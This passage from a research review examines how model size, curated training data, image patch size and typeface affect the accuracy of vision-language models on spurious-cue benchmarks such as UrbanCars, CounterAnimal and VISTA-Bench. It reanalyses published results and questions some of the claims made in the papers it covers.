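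The larger model did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and equally well in one, so that average misleadingly suggests that larger models consistently do worse. Nearly all the published scores move in steps of 0.4 points, so each group probably had about 250 test images, with a sampling error of roughly three points. Many of the changes are far larger than that. For one design trained on LAION-2B, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4%, as model size increased.

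Splitting the 26 comparisons by family, which the paper does not do, locates the harm:

| Models compared | Comparisons | Larger model better | Larger model worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and SigLIP2 | 9 | 2 | 7 | −14.9 points |
| All others | 17 | 10 | 6 | +1.5 points |

Outside two related families, larger models were therefore slightly better on average. The pattern is irregular even within SigLIP, where the model with 86.4% is not the smallest. The 26 comparisons also overlap, since a set of four model sizes produces six of them, so they are not 26 independent results.

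For backgrounds alone, the results are more favourable to large models. The researchers calculated the correlations separately according to which cue contradicted the type of car:

| Cue that contradicts the car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Added object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

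A misleading object weakened the relation between model size and accuracy, but a wrong background hardly did. This makes the study easier to reconcile with CounterAnimal, which varied the background and also found that larger models did better. *From What to How* likewise reports that larger CLIP models do better on pictures with spurious features.

Patch size may explain some of the errors. In seven sets of models that differed only in patch width, increasing the width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points, and accuracy fell in six of the seven sets. Larger patches give the network less detail about the car, while a street or a field remains easy to recognise.

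### Whether curated data explains the differences

Sarridis and colleagues regard the choice of training data as more important than size. Their main example compares two collections of similar size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a collection selected by a filtering network, averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars group. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the paper describes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes the gap of almost 25 points to curation alone.

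These averages do not support so strong a claim because they mix different kinds of network. The DFNDR-2B row is almost the same as the row for the MobileCLIP2 family, which averaged 80.1%, so the two rows apparently describe nearly the same models. Anything else that distinguishes MobileCLIP2 could have contributed to its high score. DFNDR-2B also went through an extra step, called dataset reinforcement, that an ordinary filtered collection does not.

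Other pairs of collections give a different picture:

| Approximate size | More carefully selected | Less carefully selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | DFN-2B: 62.8% | LAION-2B: 62.2% |
| 1 billion | DataComp-1B: 62.0% | CommonPool-1B: 62.0% |
| 400 million | OpenAI-400M: 48.7%; MetaCLIP-400M: 47.5% | LAION-400M: 60.3% |

The models in these pairs also differ in network, so the pairs do not prove that data selection is useless. In seven sets of models that differed only in their data, Sarridis and colleagues found that curated and larger collections tended to do better. Curated data also did better on CounterAnimal, where the drop with ViT-L/14 was 15.96 points for LAION-2B and 10.22 for DFN-2B. Curation probably helps in some cases, but nobody has shown that it produces a gain of 25 points.

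The correlation with the amount of data needs a similar qualification, because much of it may come from very weak models. Models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool collections averaged 21.2% on UrbanCars with 13 million pictures, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with one billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Those trained on the smallest collection scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so they could hardly recognise anything. Above about a billion pictures, more data brought no gain in this series. That would agree with Wang and colleagues, who started at 400 million and found little benefit from more.

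UrbanCars has the same weaknesses as other datasets of pasted images, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting their errors on real streets. Sarridis and colleagues tested no proprietary models and none with more than 3.6 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for large chat models.

A developer choosing a public model would do well to test candidates on groups relevant to the task, since only six models were among the best 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. One of the six was a fairly small SigLIP2 model.

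### The same text in different typefaces

Newer vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about a page of text. To test the effect of typeface, researchers print the same question in several typefaces, give the model each picture, and compare its answers. The size and layout have to stay the same.

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The questions were printed at the same size in Arial, Times New Roman, Cambria and Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. The first three fonts gave similar results, although Arial has no serifs and the other two do. Brush Script lowered accuracy on all four sets of questions. The largest effect was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.5% with Arial and 64.5% with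 Brush Script.

Turning the typed text into an image lowered accuracy more than changing the font did. The same model answered 76.0% of the MMLU questions correctly when it received them as typed text. Showing them as images in Arial lowered its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and changing the font to Brush Script lowered it by another four. Accuracy was lowest at a font size of 9 points and highest between 32 and 48.

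*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. It compares a standard typeface, the same typeface in inverted colours, a monospaced typeface and one that imitates handwriting. The choice changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. The handwriting typeface lowered accuracy by far the most, while inverted colours and the monospaced typeface had little effect.

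The 47 points are the most extreme result among many combinations of model and test, so they do not contradict the four points for Brush Script. The handwriting typefaces and the questions also differed. A reader who misses a word in a multiple-choice question can often still find the answer, but one who misreads a digit in an arithmetic problem usually can't.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models read typefaces well if they were common in the training data and badly if they were not. If so, the cause is the same one that affected the Census readers of 1992, whose training data also lacked some varieties. The results fit this explanation but do not test it, because handwriting typefaces are also harder to read. If people also make more mistakes with these typefaces, part of the models' loss of accuracy comes from poor legibility rather than a spurious distinction.

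Researchers disagree about whether typeface matters. Sprang and colleagues reported that it had no effect on consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer to typed text and to a picture of that text. Sun and colleagues, who did find an effect, attribute the difference to having measured accuracy instead. This explanation seems incomplete. If handwriting turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the answer to the picture no longer matches the answer to the typed text, so consistency should fall too. One team's typefaces may have been harder to read than the other's.

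### Misreading the text or reasoning less about it

A model that answers a printed question wrongly may still have read it correctly. Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and found that when a question came as a picture, models often skipped the intermediate steps of a calculation and wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter.

To separate the two causes, the researchers had models copy out the text and then answer the copy as a new typed question. On a set of school mathematics problems, InternVL3-8B answered 42.5% correctly from the picture and 87.9% from its own copy, so it could read most of the problems well enough to solve them. Training models on pictures of questions, paired with their own detailed answers to the typed versions, raised accuracy on pictures to at least the level for typed text.

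The overall quality of the copies correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.24). Misreading a single operator can make a calculation wrong, while several
 misread words elsewhere, even ten, may do no harm. A typeface test should therefore record both the copied text and the answer, because if only the answer changes, the typeface has affected something other than reading.

Artificial test pictures can also exaggerate the problem. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about scientific articles. It was right 53.3% of the time with typed text and 70.8% with pictures of the original pages. Accuracy was lower when the researchers printed the same text on a plain white image. Models may have seen far more real documents than images like this in training, even though black text on a white background looks neutral to a person.

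### Naming a typeface

Other experiments test whether models can identify typefaces. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 models with 26 typefaces in four writing systems. The models could read the text almost perfectly and name its colour, but they were poor at recognising font style, and larger models were not reliably better. Further training on a small set of artificial examples improved recognition of other properties but hardly helped with style. In the harder version of the test in *Texture or Semantics?* (2025), one model with eight billion weights did best on Times New Roman, with six correct answers in 60 trials.

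In these tests the typeface is the label, so a low score doesn't show that a model is making a spurious distinction. Reading doesn't require identifying the typeface, so a model that reads well may discard that information, just as the networks trained to name the consonant in Korean syllables discarded the vowel. But the shapes of the letters can still affect a model's answers even if it can't name the typeface.

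### Larger chat models and the models of late 2026

There is less evidence on how backgrounds affect large chat models. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal with a choice of 20 labels. Between the easy and hard photographs, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% for MiniGPT4 and from 40.1% to 30.1% for LLaVA-1.5. These drops are smaller than those of many CLIP models, but the chat models were wrong on more than half of even the easy photographs, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Newer chat models in the unlearning experiments still scored below 50% on their worst group before further training.

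For text, the largest recent comparison is that of Liu and colleagues, who gave more than 30 models 1,500 questions both as typed text and as pictures:

| Model | Typed text | Picture of the text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |

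Model size does not explain these differences. InternVL3.5-241B, with 241 billion weights, has the largest drop in the table, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with about seven billion, lost only 0.3 points. However, the table compares typed text with pictures and does not isolate the effect of the typeface.

None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026 with changed backgrounds or typefaces. The newest proprietary models these studies cover are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the published comparison of four typefaces in *VISTA-Bench* covers only two open models with about eight billion weights each. Other teams may have run such tests on newer systems, but results for older or smaller models do not establish whether the leading models are sensitive to these changes.
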